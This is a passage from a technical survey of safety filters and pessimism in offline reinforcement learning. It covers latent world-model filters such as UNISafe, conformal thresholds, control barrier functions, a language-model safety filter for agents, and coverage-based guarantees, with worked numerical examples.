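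## Do learned safety filters recognise what their data never showed?

The shields in these experiments kept a count for every state and action, so a rarely used route had wide intervals. A robot that works from camera images has no such counts, because almost no image occurs twice. Its safety filter must generalise from logged images to new ones.

### Filters inside a learned world model

Such robots often use a world model, which is a set of neural networks trained on logged images and actions. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a third classifies each latent state as a failure or not. Feeding each prediction back into the second network produces a sequence of predicted future states without moving the robot.

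*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) starts from a latent safety filter, which learns the violation value inside these imagined futures. If the paper's signs are reversed, the backup has the same form as FISOR's, with a latent state z in place of the state s. But the world model predicts the next state, so the minimum can include any action, logged or not. When the robot acts, the filter predicts where a proposed action leads. If the violation value there is above a cut-off slightly below zero, the filter substitutes the action with the lowest violation value.

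A simulated Dubins car, which drives at a constant speed and can only steer, shows how a learned safety filter can fail to recognise a hazard missing from its data. The car must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but no training run entered the rectangle. When the world model predicts a drive into the rectangle, the imagined car enters it and then reappears somewhere safe. This is probably because the model learned to produce scenes like those in the logs, none of which shows a car inside the rectangle.

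The minimum over actions favours steering that leads to such an escape, just as it favoured the parking brake that no driver had used. Backups then spread the error to earlier states, so the filter can miss even hazards that the logs contain.

### Treating uncertainty as failure

The remedy that Seo and colleagues propose, UNISafe, trains a separate ensemble of five or ten networks to predict the next latent state. Each network outputs a mean and a spread. UNISafe measures their disagreement as

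(entropy of the averaged prediction) − (average entropy of the individual predictions)

where entropy describes how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, the difference is zero, because they agree about how much is down to chance. If each confidently predicts a different outcome, the averaged prediction is far more spread out than any single one. For ten equally confident networks, the measure runs from 0 to ln 10, or about 2.3. It thus responds to ambiguity and ignores chance.

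UNISafe scores the step rather than the state it leads to. Once the imagined car has reappeared somewhere safe, its new position looks ordinary even though the jump was odd. In a test with 1,000 safe training runs that never included the hazard, the filter passed 44% of unsafe states when its detector used only imagined states. A similar detector that also used actions reduced this to 12%, and UNISafe's ensemble reduced it to 5%.

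The last change is to the constraint itself. With u as the disagreement on the latest step, ε as a threshold and κ as a positive constant, UNISafe replaces h with

max{ h(z), κ(u − ε) }

A step with too much disagreement now counts as a violation even if nothing visibly goes wrong, and the violation value steers the robot away from states where such steps become unavoidable. Action C, which has no rows, would fail here as it did under the upper confidence bound if the networks disagree about it. If even the fallback action exceeds the threshold, one version of the filter halts the robot and leaves the decision to a person.

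### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold like ε from examples. For a task with stacked blocks, Seo and colleagues kept 100 runs out of the networks' training data. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that 95% of its steps did not exceed. They used the 96th smallest of these 100 levels as the threshold.

If a new run comes from the same source, its level is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most 5 in 101, or just under 5%. In general, with N runs and a permitted error of α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest level, where the brackets mean rounding up.

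If the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely, then it has at least a 95% chance of keeping at least 95% of its steps within the threshold. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

This limits false alarms on familiar runs. It doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any minimum share of unfamiliar steps, because the calculation includes none. For example, ten identical networks would never disagree, so their threshold would be zero and the filter would catch nothing, even though the limit on false alarms would still hold.

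The stated probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues used 30 calibration runs and allowed a 10% error. With so few runs, there is a 41% chance that the resulting threshold covers fewer than 90% of new runs, and a 4% chance that it covers fewer than 80%.

In the test with the missing hazard, the conformal threshold gave a false-safe rate of 5% and a false-unsafe rate of 7%. Raising it by 0.3 increased the false-safe rate to 56%, while lowering it by 0.3 increased the false-unsafe rate to 15%. The conformal threshold kept both error rates low, but the guarantee doesn't explain why, since it would also hold for the higher threshold.

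### How UNISafe performed as coverage changed

Seo and colleagues varied the data's coverage by adding different numbers of random runs, some of which entered unsafe states, to 1,000 runs by an expert driver who never entered one. The table gives each filter's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states it classifies correctly, so a filter that classifies every state as safe scores 50%.

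| Random runs added | Unsafe share of the data | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 8.9% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 97% | 97% |

UNISafe helps most when unsafe states are rare in the logs and makes no difference once they are common. With 50 random runs, the plain filter had a false-safe rate of 30% and UNISafe had 5%. The reported averages imply false-unsafe rates of about 2% for the plain filter and 7% for UNISafe, so UNISafe lowered the false-safe rate far more than it raised the false-unsafe rate. From 181 safe starting points that faced the obstacle, the plain filter kept the car safe in 63% of runs and UNISafe in 82%.

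Driving the car off the edge of the map is safe, but UNISafe would have treated it as a failure because no logs came from there. Seo and colleagues prevented this by using the car's true position to switch off the penalty outside the map. A system with only logs would lack the information to determine where to switch it off.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The filters learned from 3,000 safe and unsafe runs and then supervised the same task policy from 1,000 random starts. (CQL and COMBO are conservative offline methods, which lower the estimated value of actions unlike those in the logs.)

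| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating chance from ambiguity | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The variant in the last row had the fewest failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. Its measure of disagreement includes randomness, so it also avoids steps that are merely unpredictable.

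Both conservative methods did worse than the plain filter. Seo and colleagues explain that directly lowering the values moves the boundary between safe and unsafe away from zero, so they had to search for a new cut-off using calibration data. The shift matters more for a filter, which applies a threshold, than for a learner that only ranks actions. A policy whose reward included a penalty for uncertainty also did badly, failing in 63% of runs. UNISafe failed in 26% but left a third of the runs unfinished.

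A real robot replayed 50 recorded movement sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe, even though the plain filter had a stricter cut-off. Because every replayed sequence had originally ended in failure, the test provides little evidence of how often UNISafe blocks safe moves.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

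UNISafe relies on disagreement to show when the world model is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this on four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure run. They had a world model predict 50 steps ahead, ran the same actions in the simulator, and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's.

When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's disagreement started high but soon fell to its normal level, even as the position error grew. The imagined futures seemed to drift back towards familiar situations, where the networks agree. The model also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. In Berger and colleagues' comparison model, which works on joint positions instead of images, predictions from unfamiliar states became unstable and disagreement stayed high.

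They measured rewards rather than safety values, and they call the evidence for the drift itself qualitative because it comes from two-dimensional plots of example runs. UNISafe also has some protection, because the violation value keeps the worst moment of a run. If the first jump in disagreement exceeds the threshold, it still counts after disagreement falls. A gradual departure is harder to catch. In rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed low throughout while the error built up.

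Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a failure that UNISafe missed. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a Dubins car, then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement between the networks was no higher on the patch than elsewhere and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The networks had all learned the car's ordinary motion, so they made the same wrong prediction on the patch.

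The logs contained plenty of driving, but under conditions that no longer held, so thin coverage was not really the cause here. More runs without the patch would presumably have made the networks agree even more closely, just as more rows made the learner more confident in the sharp turn that drivers took only on dry roads.

Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its safety cut-off by comparing each safety estimate with the estimate one step later. It also failed on the patch. Both estimates came from training in the same faulty model, so they could be consistent but wrong.

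UNISafe was too conservative when a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model by changing its time step or feeding it old images. UNISafe then had the fewest failures of the methods they compared, but it repeatedly classified states as unfamiliar, and the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect the task's many contacts and dimensions make the networks disagree more. If so, the same estimator can be too optimistic in one task and too conservative in another, depending on how disagreement relates to error.

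### Correcting the filter with observed errors

Cao and Bansal's own filter watches the prediction errors themselves. At each step, it measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new camera image. It then evaluates the next action by the worst violation value near the predicted state ẑ:

V̄(ẑ) = max of V(z) over all z within distance q of ẑ

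This is a worst case over an ambiguity set whose radius q grows when recent predictions were poor and shrinks when they were good. On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and the filter turned the car away before it reached the obstacle.

Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius to target a chosen rate of misses, which are errors larger than q. The target was 20% in the arm experiments. The method keeps a working rate that starts at the target, falls by 4 percentage points after each miss and rises by 1 point after each step without one. A lower working rate means a larger radius. The rises and falls balance only if one step in five is a miss.

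This works for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not, but only in the long run. With these settings, the actual miss rate is guaranteed to be within 17 percentage points of the target after 100 steps and within 1.7 points after 1,000.

Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large one would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical. They set the cap by ordinary conformal prediction, which again requires exchangeable runs. For their hardware settings, the combined guarantee is that, with at least 75% probability, misses make up no more than 45% of steps, plus the allowance for short runs. This guarantee is weak, and it covers prediction errors, not violations. They also acknowledge that a filter can itself break exchangeability by taking recovery actions that are missing from the calibration runs. The same applies to UNISafe.

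The experimental results are stronger than the guarantee. A real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a throw that missed counted as a failure. Cao and Bansal recorded 20 successful and 20 failed throws under each of three conditions, then replayed them all with four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

In ordinary conditions, every filter rescued a good number of the failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter rescued many throws, but the plain filter and ACoFi rescued few. When the world model received images that were ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, the new filter made twice as many rescues as the next best. UNISafe did not stall in these runs, but replays of fixed movements give a filter little opportunity to stall.

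The method's violation value comes from logged runs, but the method goes beyond fixed logs because every correction needs an observation from the system in operation. Each correction therefore comes after the first bad prediction. The slippery patch gave the car some warning before the obstacle, but there would be no warning with the door that leads to a ledge.

### Lowering safety scores away from the data

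A filter can also learn caution from the logs alone, without a measure of disagreement. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, do this with a control barrier function. This is a score B that is zero or above in safe states, the reverse of the violation value, and for which some action always satisfies

(rate of change of B) + γ(B) ≥ 0

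where γ is now an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The score may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If B is a robot's distance from a wall and γ(B) is half of B per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 4 m away and at 0.5 m/s from 1 m. The filter replaces a proposed action with the closest one that satisfies the condition.

Tabbara and Sibai train a neural network on states labelled safe or unsafe and add a term for unfamiliar states. At each safe logged state, they draw random actions, predict the next states x′ with a learned model, and push down

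τ · ln Σ exp(B(x′)/τ)

For a small τ, this is close to the highest score among the predicted states, which is the one the optimizer's curse would make attractive. The labels of similar safe states in the logs push the score back up, but nothing does so where the logs are empty. The method is therefore designed to err towards false-unsafe verdicts.

In an image-based navigation task, a controller that copied the logs collided in 36% of runs. Adding an ordinary learned barrier function as a filter cut this to 6%, and the conservative version cut it to zero. Success fell from 98% without a filter to 68% with the ordinary version and 86% with the conservative one, so the added caution improved both safety and success. A learned filter can evidently be worse than none. In a simulated swimming task with a speed limit, the average penalty for exceeding the limit, over five controllers, was 1.49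 without a filter, 2.34 with the ordinary version and 0.59 with the conservative one.

Pessimism worked here but failed in block plucking. One difference is that here the labels of logged states keep the boundary at zero while the extra term lowers scores elsewhere. The tasks were also simpler, and Tabbara and Sibai did not compare their method with UNISafe. They offer no formal guarantee, and with one of the five controllers the cost stayed above the limit of 1 on both robot tasks.

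Cruder labels can make a controller much less successful. An earlier method marks a state as unsafe if the action leading to it would be unusual in the logs. In a two-dimensional navigation task, this method cut the copying controller's success rate from 96% to 10%. The logged runs passed close to each other, so the method marked as unsafe many states that other runs had crossed without trouble.

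*Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to the next state. It labels an unlabelled state as safe only if its network can find an action that leads to a state the network classifies as both safe and familiar. This stops one unreliable safe label from justifying another, but a safe state whose neighbours are missing from the logs is wrongly labelled unsafe.

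### Testing the estimated safe set

Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, apply conformal prediction to the safe set itself, whereas UNISafe applies it to disagreement. Their method, SafeFQL, learns a violation value by expectile regression, much as FISOR does, along with a fast policy. They then sample states that the value classifies as feasible and check whether the policy stays within the limit from each one. If too many samples fail, they lower the cut-off for the violation value from zero to a negative number, which shrinks the estimated safe set.

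Their formula is the binomial bound used earlier for actions A and B, applied to sampled states instead of logged rows. If the policy stays safe from all 59 sampled states, then with 95% confidence it fails from at most 5% of the states in the set.

The 5% limit applies to an average over states drawn in the same way as the samples. Suppose 2% of the set consists of states beside a loading bay that are wrongly classed as safe. The set would meet the limit, but a robot whose task takes it to the bay would enter those states on every trip. The theorem also assumes that the cut-off is fixed in advance, but the procedure tries several before choosing one.

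A learner with only logs can't run the check. It requires the outcome of the new policy from each sampled state, which logs of someone else's behaviour don't contain. A simulator can supply those outcomes, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

The correction was zero in four of the six test tasks, and −0.07 and −0.04 in the other two. SafeFQL had no violations from 500 random starts in a task where a boat must avoid obstacles in a drifting river. The learned boundary was apparently accurate before correction, but the boat's logs held a million steps of random steering from starting points all over the map. Tayal and colleagues did not test how large the correction would be with sparse logs.

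### Safety values for language-model agents

The same mathematics can apply to an AI agent that reads and writes text. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to act as this kind of safety filter, called ReGuard. It reads a text description of the situation, estimates a safety value for each possible action, and replaces unsafe actions instead of just refusing to act. In one test, a language model steers a simulated car past obstacles by choosing between left, right and straight on.

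When ReGuard steered the car itself, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a filter with access to the car's exact position. It correctly classified nearly all safe actions, but it also classified as safe 44% of the actions after which its own fallback policy could not keep the car safe. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the value function overestimates the fallback's ability to recover.

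As with FOCAL's critic, a safe continuation may have existed in some of these cases, since ReGuard's judgments of whether any safe action existed closely matched those of the filter with exact positions. But that helps little if a system has only this fallback. Two larger language models given only instructions made more extreme errors. Llama-3.1-70B passed 95% of the unsafe actions, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning rejected 98% of the safe ones.

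This is the optimistic error in a value learned from text. However, ReGuard learned by acting in simulators, not from a fixed set of transcripts, and Pandya and colleagues did not vary what share of possible situations its training covered. It seems to be an open question whether values learned only from transcripts of language-model agents become too optimistic as the transcripts cover fewer situations. There is some reason to expect this, because an agent's action can be any text, so any set of transcripts omits almost everything the agent might do. A transcript may also end before an action's consequences appear.

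## Is staying close to the logs a safe fallback?

When a learner can't determine whether an unfamiliar action is safe, it can fall back on what the operators in the logs did. Most safe offline methods include some version of this rule. Keswani and colleagues describe the usual formulation as maximising expected reward with one cap on expected cost and another on how far the policy departs from the behaviour policy. The second cap's effect on safety depends on how the operators behaved.

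### What pessimism guarantees

A pessimistic learner gives each action the lowest value that the logs make plausible, then picks the action with the highest such value. The true value of the chosen action is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of any other action *c*. From this, Jiang and Xie derive that, as long as the bounds hold,

value(c) − value(chosen) ≤ value(c) − lower bound(c)

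If a safe ending counts as 1 and a violation as 0, the lower bounds for actions A, B and C are 96.4%, 74.1% and 0%, so the learner chooses A. If A's true violation rate is 2%, the formula guarantees that the chosen action is at most 1.6 percentage points worse than A. The choice could be up to 25.9 points worse than B if B never fails, and up to 100 points worse than C if C never fails, so the formula guarantees nothing relative to C.

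The learner therefore does nearly as well as the best action that the logs cover well. If one of those actions is comfortably within the tolerance, the learner's choice will be too. But if every well-covered action fails 8% of the time, the guarantee allows a choice that fails just as often.

### Coverage over a whole run

For runs of H steps, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, write the coverage ratio used earlier for actions A, B and C as a coefficient:

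C(π) = max over states s and actions a of d(s, a) / (H · μ(s, a))

where d(s, a) is how often the policy takes action *a* in state *s* per run, on average, and μ(s, a) is that pair's share of the logs.

A single rarely logged step can determine the coefficient of a whole policy. Suppose a robot turns left or right at a junction and then drives down a corridor. In 1,000 logged runs, drivers turned left 900 times, so the logs contain 2,000 rows, 900 for each of the two steps on the left and 100 for each on the right. Each left-hand step makes up 45% of the rows and half the steps of a policy that always turns left, so that policy's coefficient is 0.5/0.45, or about 1.1. For a policy that always turns right, the coefficient is 0.5/0.05, or 10. Now suppose that the driver hugged the wall in only one of the 100 right-hand runs. A policy that turns right and hugs the wall has a coefficient of 1,000,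 even though the logs contain 100 rows for its first step.

In Jiang and Xie's guarantees, the possible loss grows with √(C/n), where *n* is the number of rows. Without pessimism, C is the largest coefficient of any policy the learner considers, which here is 1,000. With pessimism, C is the coefficient of whichever policy the learner is compared with, such as 1.1 for always turning left. In that comparison, a learner without pessimism would need about 900 times as many rows for the same guarantee. Theorists call the weaker requirement, that the logs cover only the comparison policy, single-policy coverage.

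Logs that cover a good policy well aren't always enough. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two routes, where the action that operators always took earns 1 at the end of the first route and 0 at the end of the second. Earning 1 on the second route requires choosing correctly between two actions that nobody ever took, and the wrong one earns −2.

The learner can work out that each route is worth at most 1, but not which route is which. Its data contains only separate steps, and the routes pass through so many states that it can rarely link one step to the next. A learner that guesses the route loses about half a point on average, even though the best policy has a coefficient of at most 2. To do better, it must either detect a small difference in the first reward or have enough rows to link the steps, and this can take arbitrarily many rows.

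### The penalised backup

Over several steps, a pessimistic learner can subtract a penalty in every backup:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + average over next states s′ of [ max over actions a′ of Q(s′, a′) ] − b(s, a)

Here r is the reward and b(s, a) bounds the error in the estimate for that state and action. For violation probabilities, the learner adds the penalty and takes the minimum over actions.

Jiang and Xie show that the resulting policy falls short of any other policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the other policy's path, whatever the penalties are elsewhere. The factor is two because the estimate may already be too low by *b* before the learner subtracts *b*.

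In the earlier two-station example, Hoeffding's inequality with two-sided 95% confidence gives a penalty of 6.8 percentage points for A and 43 for B. The learned policy is then at most 27 points worse than taking A twice. The limit relative to taking B twice is 172 points, which guarantees nothing because two policies can differ by at most 100 points.

For neural networks, a valid penalty is hard to compute, so many methods instead penalise the logarithm of the ratio between the learned policy's probability of taking an action and the behaviour policy's. Jiang and Xie consider this a very weak restraint. If a policy is twice as likely as the drivers to take each of 20 actions in a row, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole sequence, but the logarithm at each step is only 0.69. A policy can therefore stay fairly close to the drivers at every step and still reach situations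 they hardly ever encountered.

### Pessimism about both cost and reward

Penalising reward doesn't enforce a safety limit, so *Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization* (Amani and Yang, 2021) presents a method, Safe-DPVI, that is pessimistic about both safety cost and reward. Safe-DPVI first adds an error margin to each action's estimated cost to get an upper bound, and keeps only the mixtures of actions whose average upper bound is within the limit. It then uses the penalised backup to choose the mixture with the highest reward.

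With a 5% limit on violations, the upper bounds of 3.6% for A and 25.9% for B would alone allow the learner to take B up to about 6% of the time. Suppose B earned an average reward of 0.9 in its 10 rows, while A earned 0.8 in its 400. After the penalties above, B is worth 0.47 and A is worth 0.73, so the learner always takes A.

If the error margins hold, the chosen policy meets the limit at every step, but the risk over a whole run can still be much higher.

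Safe-DPVI also requires a known safe policy, which it always keeps among its options. Amani and Yang suggest that this policy could be a company's current strategy. By requiring it, the method assumes that every state has a safe action, so it can't represent a trolley that is already going too fast to stop.

The guarantee on reward also depends on the known policy. Ordinary pessimism multiplies the penalties by 2, but Safe-DPVI multiplies them by 2 + 2H/(limit − cost of the known policy), where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, a 5% limit and a known policy with a 1% cost, the multiplier is 1,002. With sparse logs, the learned policy may be safe but earn far less reward than the best safe policy.

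### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Staying close to the logs can produce good behaviour even when the reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards.

In the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained on wrong rewards often did better than the policy that had produced the data, and they stayed upright for longer. They sometimes even beat agents trained on the true rewards.

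Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of pessimism and the way the recordings ended. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls. A pessimistic learner gives a low value to anything outside the data, so it favours behaviour that stays within the data for a long time, which for Hopper means not falling. (Li and colleagues removed the final steps of these recordings when they used wrong rewards. Otherwise an agent with reversed rewards might have learned to fall in order to end its losses.)

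The effect disappeared when the data lacked this bias. On a two-legged running task where every recording lasted 1,000 steps, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that produced the data. For Hopper and a walking robot, wrong rewards also worked less well on data from a mixture of policies, because agents could then stay within the data in many ways, not all of them good. More varied logs can therefore make a pessimistic agent more dependent on a correct reward.

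They prove that, if the logs cover the best policy, a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it has while staying within the logs. If every policy that solves this problem well is also good by the true reward, the learner will do well despite the wrong reward. As a corollary, if the logs contain only safe states and some safe policy stays within them, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability.

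The safety guarantee limits this quantity:

(1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(the agent has left the logged states by step t), summing over all steps t

An agent that always leaves the logs at step T has a value of γᵀ. If γ is 0.99, an agent that always leaves at step 500 has a value of about 0.7%, so a small value is strong evidence only about the early part of a run.

To test the corollary, Li and colleagues deleted every row with a safety cost from a benchmark and ran two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised method for each task, and costs were generally low except on tasks that involved moving in circles. They call these results preliminary.

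Deleting unsafe rows doesn't remove every hazard. A trolley 2 m from the line and moving towards it at 3 m/s hasn't violated anything yet, so its row would stay. Every path from that state leaves the remaining data, so a pessimistic learner can still reject it, but only if it carries the penalty for leaving the data back far enough. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) warns that when logs contain few or no violations, many methods treat all the data as equally safe and overlook states from which a violation is unavoidable. Its method uses a language model to turn written knowledge about unsafe states into a cost function, then combines that function with a learned model of the system's motion. This reduced violations in simulated robot tasks.

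### When the familiar behaviour is dangerous

The same tendency can make a learner keep choosing a dangerous action. Suppose forklift drivers at a blind junction almost always drive straight through. The logs contain 1,000 rows of drivers doing this, with 80 collisions, and the true collision rate is 8%. Only 10 rows show a driver giving way, none with a collision, and the true collision rate for giving way is 1%.

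At 95% confidence, the upper bound is 9.6% for driving through and 25.9% for giving way. Both bounds exceed the 5% tolerance, so the learner classifies the state as infeasible, although giving way is safe. If it then picks the action with the smaller upper bound, it drives through, which has eight times the collision risk of giving way.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data may be biased against what the user intends, in which case even the correct reward would not produce the right behaviour. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) calls a dataset "tempting" if its behaviour policy gets more reward than the best policy that respects the safety limit. A learner that stays close to such data will tend to break the limit. In a "conservative" dataset, the behaviour policy stays further below the limit than that best policy but gets less reward, so a learner that stays close to it also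 gets too little reward.

One remedy is to give more weight to the safer rows. Yao and colleagues found that this worked when the logs covered all the relevant behaviour but failed with a "tempting" dataset, which lacked the necessary examples. At the junction, counting each of the 10 give-way rows 100 times would treat them as 1,000 clean rows and lower the upper bound to 0.3%, creating false confidence because the weighting adds no evidence.

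Yao and colleagues instead train a generative model to produce new stretches of behaviour with low cost and high reward, partly by combining pieces of different runs. This could help if the logs contain safe pieces that no driver combined. But it can't show how often giving way leads to a collision.

### What to do when no action passes

A system at the junction has to do something even if neither action passes. One option is to keep the existing policy, or baseline, wherever data are scarce, as SPIBB does. Galesloot and colleagues explain that if an action has no more than a set number of rows in the logs, SPIBB keeps the probability the baseline gave it. SPIBB gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with more rows.

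With a minimum of 20, the system would give way in 1% of cases, as the drivers did, and drive through in the other 99%, with a collision rate of 7.9%. SPIBB guarantees, with high probability, a policy not much worse than the baseline, so that policy is only as safe as the drivers were.

Galesloot and colleagues used lower minimums, from 3 to 7, in their experiments. With a minimum of 7, the 10 rows for giving way would allow the system to switch to it completely, which would be right here. But a low minimum also brings back the optimizer's curse, because an action that fails 20% of the time has a 17% chance of producing eight rows with no failures.

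Another option is to take the least bad action, as Galesloot and colleagues' shield does. Which action is least bad depends on the estimate:

| Ranking by | Driving through | Giving way | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 9.6% | 25.9% | drive through |
| Average, uniform prior | 8.1% | 8.3% | drive through |
| Average, Jeffreys prior | 8.0% | 4.5% | give way |
| Raw frequency | 8.0% | 0% | give way |

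It is reasonable to refuse an action because of its worst case when a safe alternative exists. When every alternative fails the test, ranking by the worst case favours the action with more data. Ranking by an average is probably better then, although the two priors give different results here.

Stopping is an action with its own risk, although it did little harm in the simulations where cautious shields left agents idle and filters stalled a robot arm. If trains pass at random about once every 10 minutes, a car that stops on a railway crossing for a minute has about a 10% chance of being there when a train comes. A drone can't safely switch off its motors in the air, and suddenly withdrawing a drug that supports a patient's blood pressure can be fatal. If operators never stopped in such situations, the logs contain no more evidence about stopping than about action C.

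Like the trolley, the system has to begin to stop early enough. If it relies on stopping as a fallback, it must check before each action that it could still stop safely afterwards.

Asking a person helps if that person can see something the logs omit, such as a puddle or another vehicle coming round the corner. It also takes time, and the system needs somewhere safe to wait for the answer. If the person is one of the drivers who always drove through, their answer may be the same as the baseline.

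Philip Thomas and colleagues developed Seldonian algorithms, which choose a candidate policy using one part of the data and test it on the rest. If the test can't establish with enough confidence that the candidate meets the limit, they return "no solution found" instead of a policy. The test uses separate data because a candidate can look safer than it is on the data used to choose it. At the junction, 10 rows for giving way are too few to pass at 5%, so the algorithm would almost certainly find no solution.

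That answer is useful before deployment, because the owners can collect more data or keep the system switched off. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends estimating coverage first and, if it is poor, waiting for more data before deploying the system. If the coverage coefficient is infinite, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions. But "no solution found" doesn't determine what a forklift already approaching the junction should do next. If the owners respond by leaving the drivers in charge, collisions continue at about 8%.

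### Averaging instead of assuming the worst

Ni and colleagues, whose method averages over an ensemble of models without a penalty for uncertainty, argue against pessimism as a general rule. How well the method did depended on the kind of data:

| Data | Datasets | Method among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

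On 12 walking and running datasets, the method scored 80.1 on average, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method. A small penalty for uncertainty barely changed the score, while the largest penalty cut it to 57.4. But on one Hopper dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, so caution still helped in some cases. On six tasks where a simulated ant had to navigate a maze, the method scored 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best conservative method that also learns a model.

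Without a penalty, the learner must limit false optimism in another way. Ni and colleagues use long imagined runs, often of several hundred steps, which make errors in the value estimate at the end of a run matter much less. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has 99% of its full weight after one step but only 8% after 256 steps.

The method ends an imagined run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the logs, so uncertainty still restricts what it learns. A stricter cut-off made the runs shorter and the value estimates far too high, and the average score on the walking and running datasets fell to 22.5.

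These results are weaker evidence about safety than about reward, because the benchmarks measured average reward and had no separate limit on violations. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real task, which is standard for these benchmarks but impossible when only logs are available.

### Pessimism about values and about decisions

Liu and colleagues object to a particular form of pessimism. Many methods first find the plausible model in which the best achievable result is lowest, then choose the action that is best in that model. Liu and colleagues call this value-centric pessimism. Policy-centric pessimism instead finds the worst result for each policy and picks the policy for which that result is highest. In their example there are two actions and two plausible models:

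| | Value of x | Value of y | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Value-centric pessimism selects model 2 because the best value under that model is 0.51, compared with 1 under model 1. It therefore chooses y, which earns nothing if model 1 is true, when x would have earned 1. Policy-centric pessimism chooses x because its worst case is 0.49, compared with 0 for y. If model 2 is true, x earns only 0.02 less than y.

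This is the same mistake as in the two-door example, where the learner chose the model before the policy. Methods that learn only the value of the best policy in each model are prone to it because they don't directly show how another policy would do in that model.

Liu and colleagues propose choosing the policy, or random mixture of policies, with the smallest worst-case shortfall from each model's best policy. Their rule gives less weight to models whose best policies have little support in the logs. In another of their examples, actions x and y each earn 1 in one model and 0 in the other, and a third action earns 0.99 in both. Their rule chooses the third action, while value-centric pessimism picks x or y and may earn 0.

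The rule still only ranks policies, so a system with a safety limit would need a separate check. If the values in the table are the chances of ending safely, x has a 51% chance of a violation under model 2. x is the better of the two actions, but neither meets a 5% limit on the chance of a violation.
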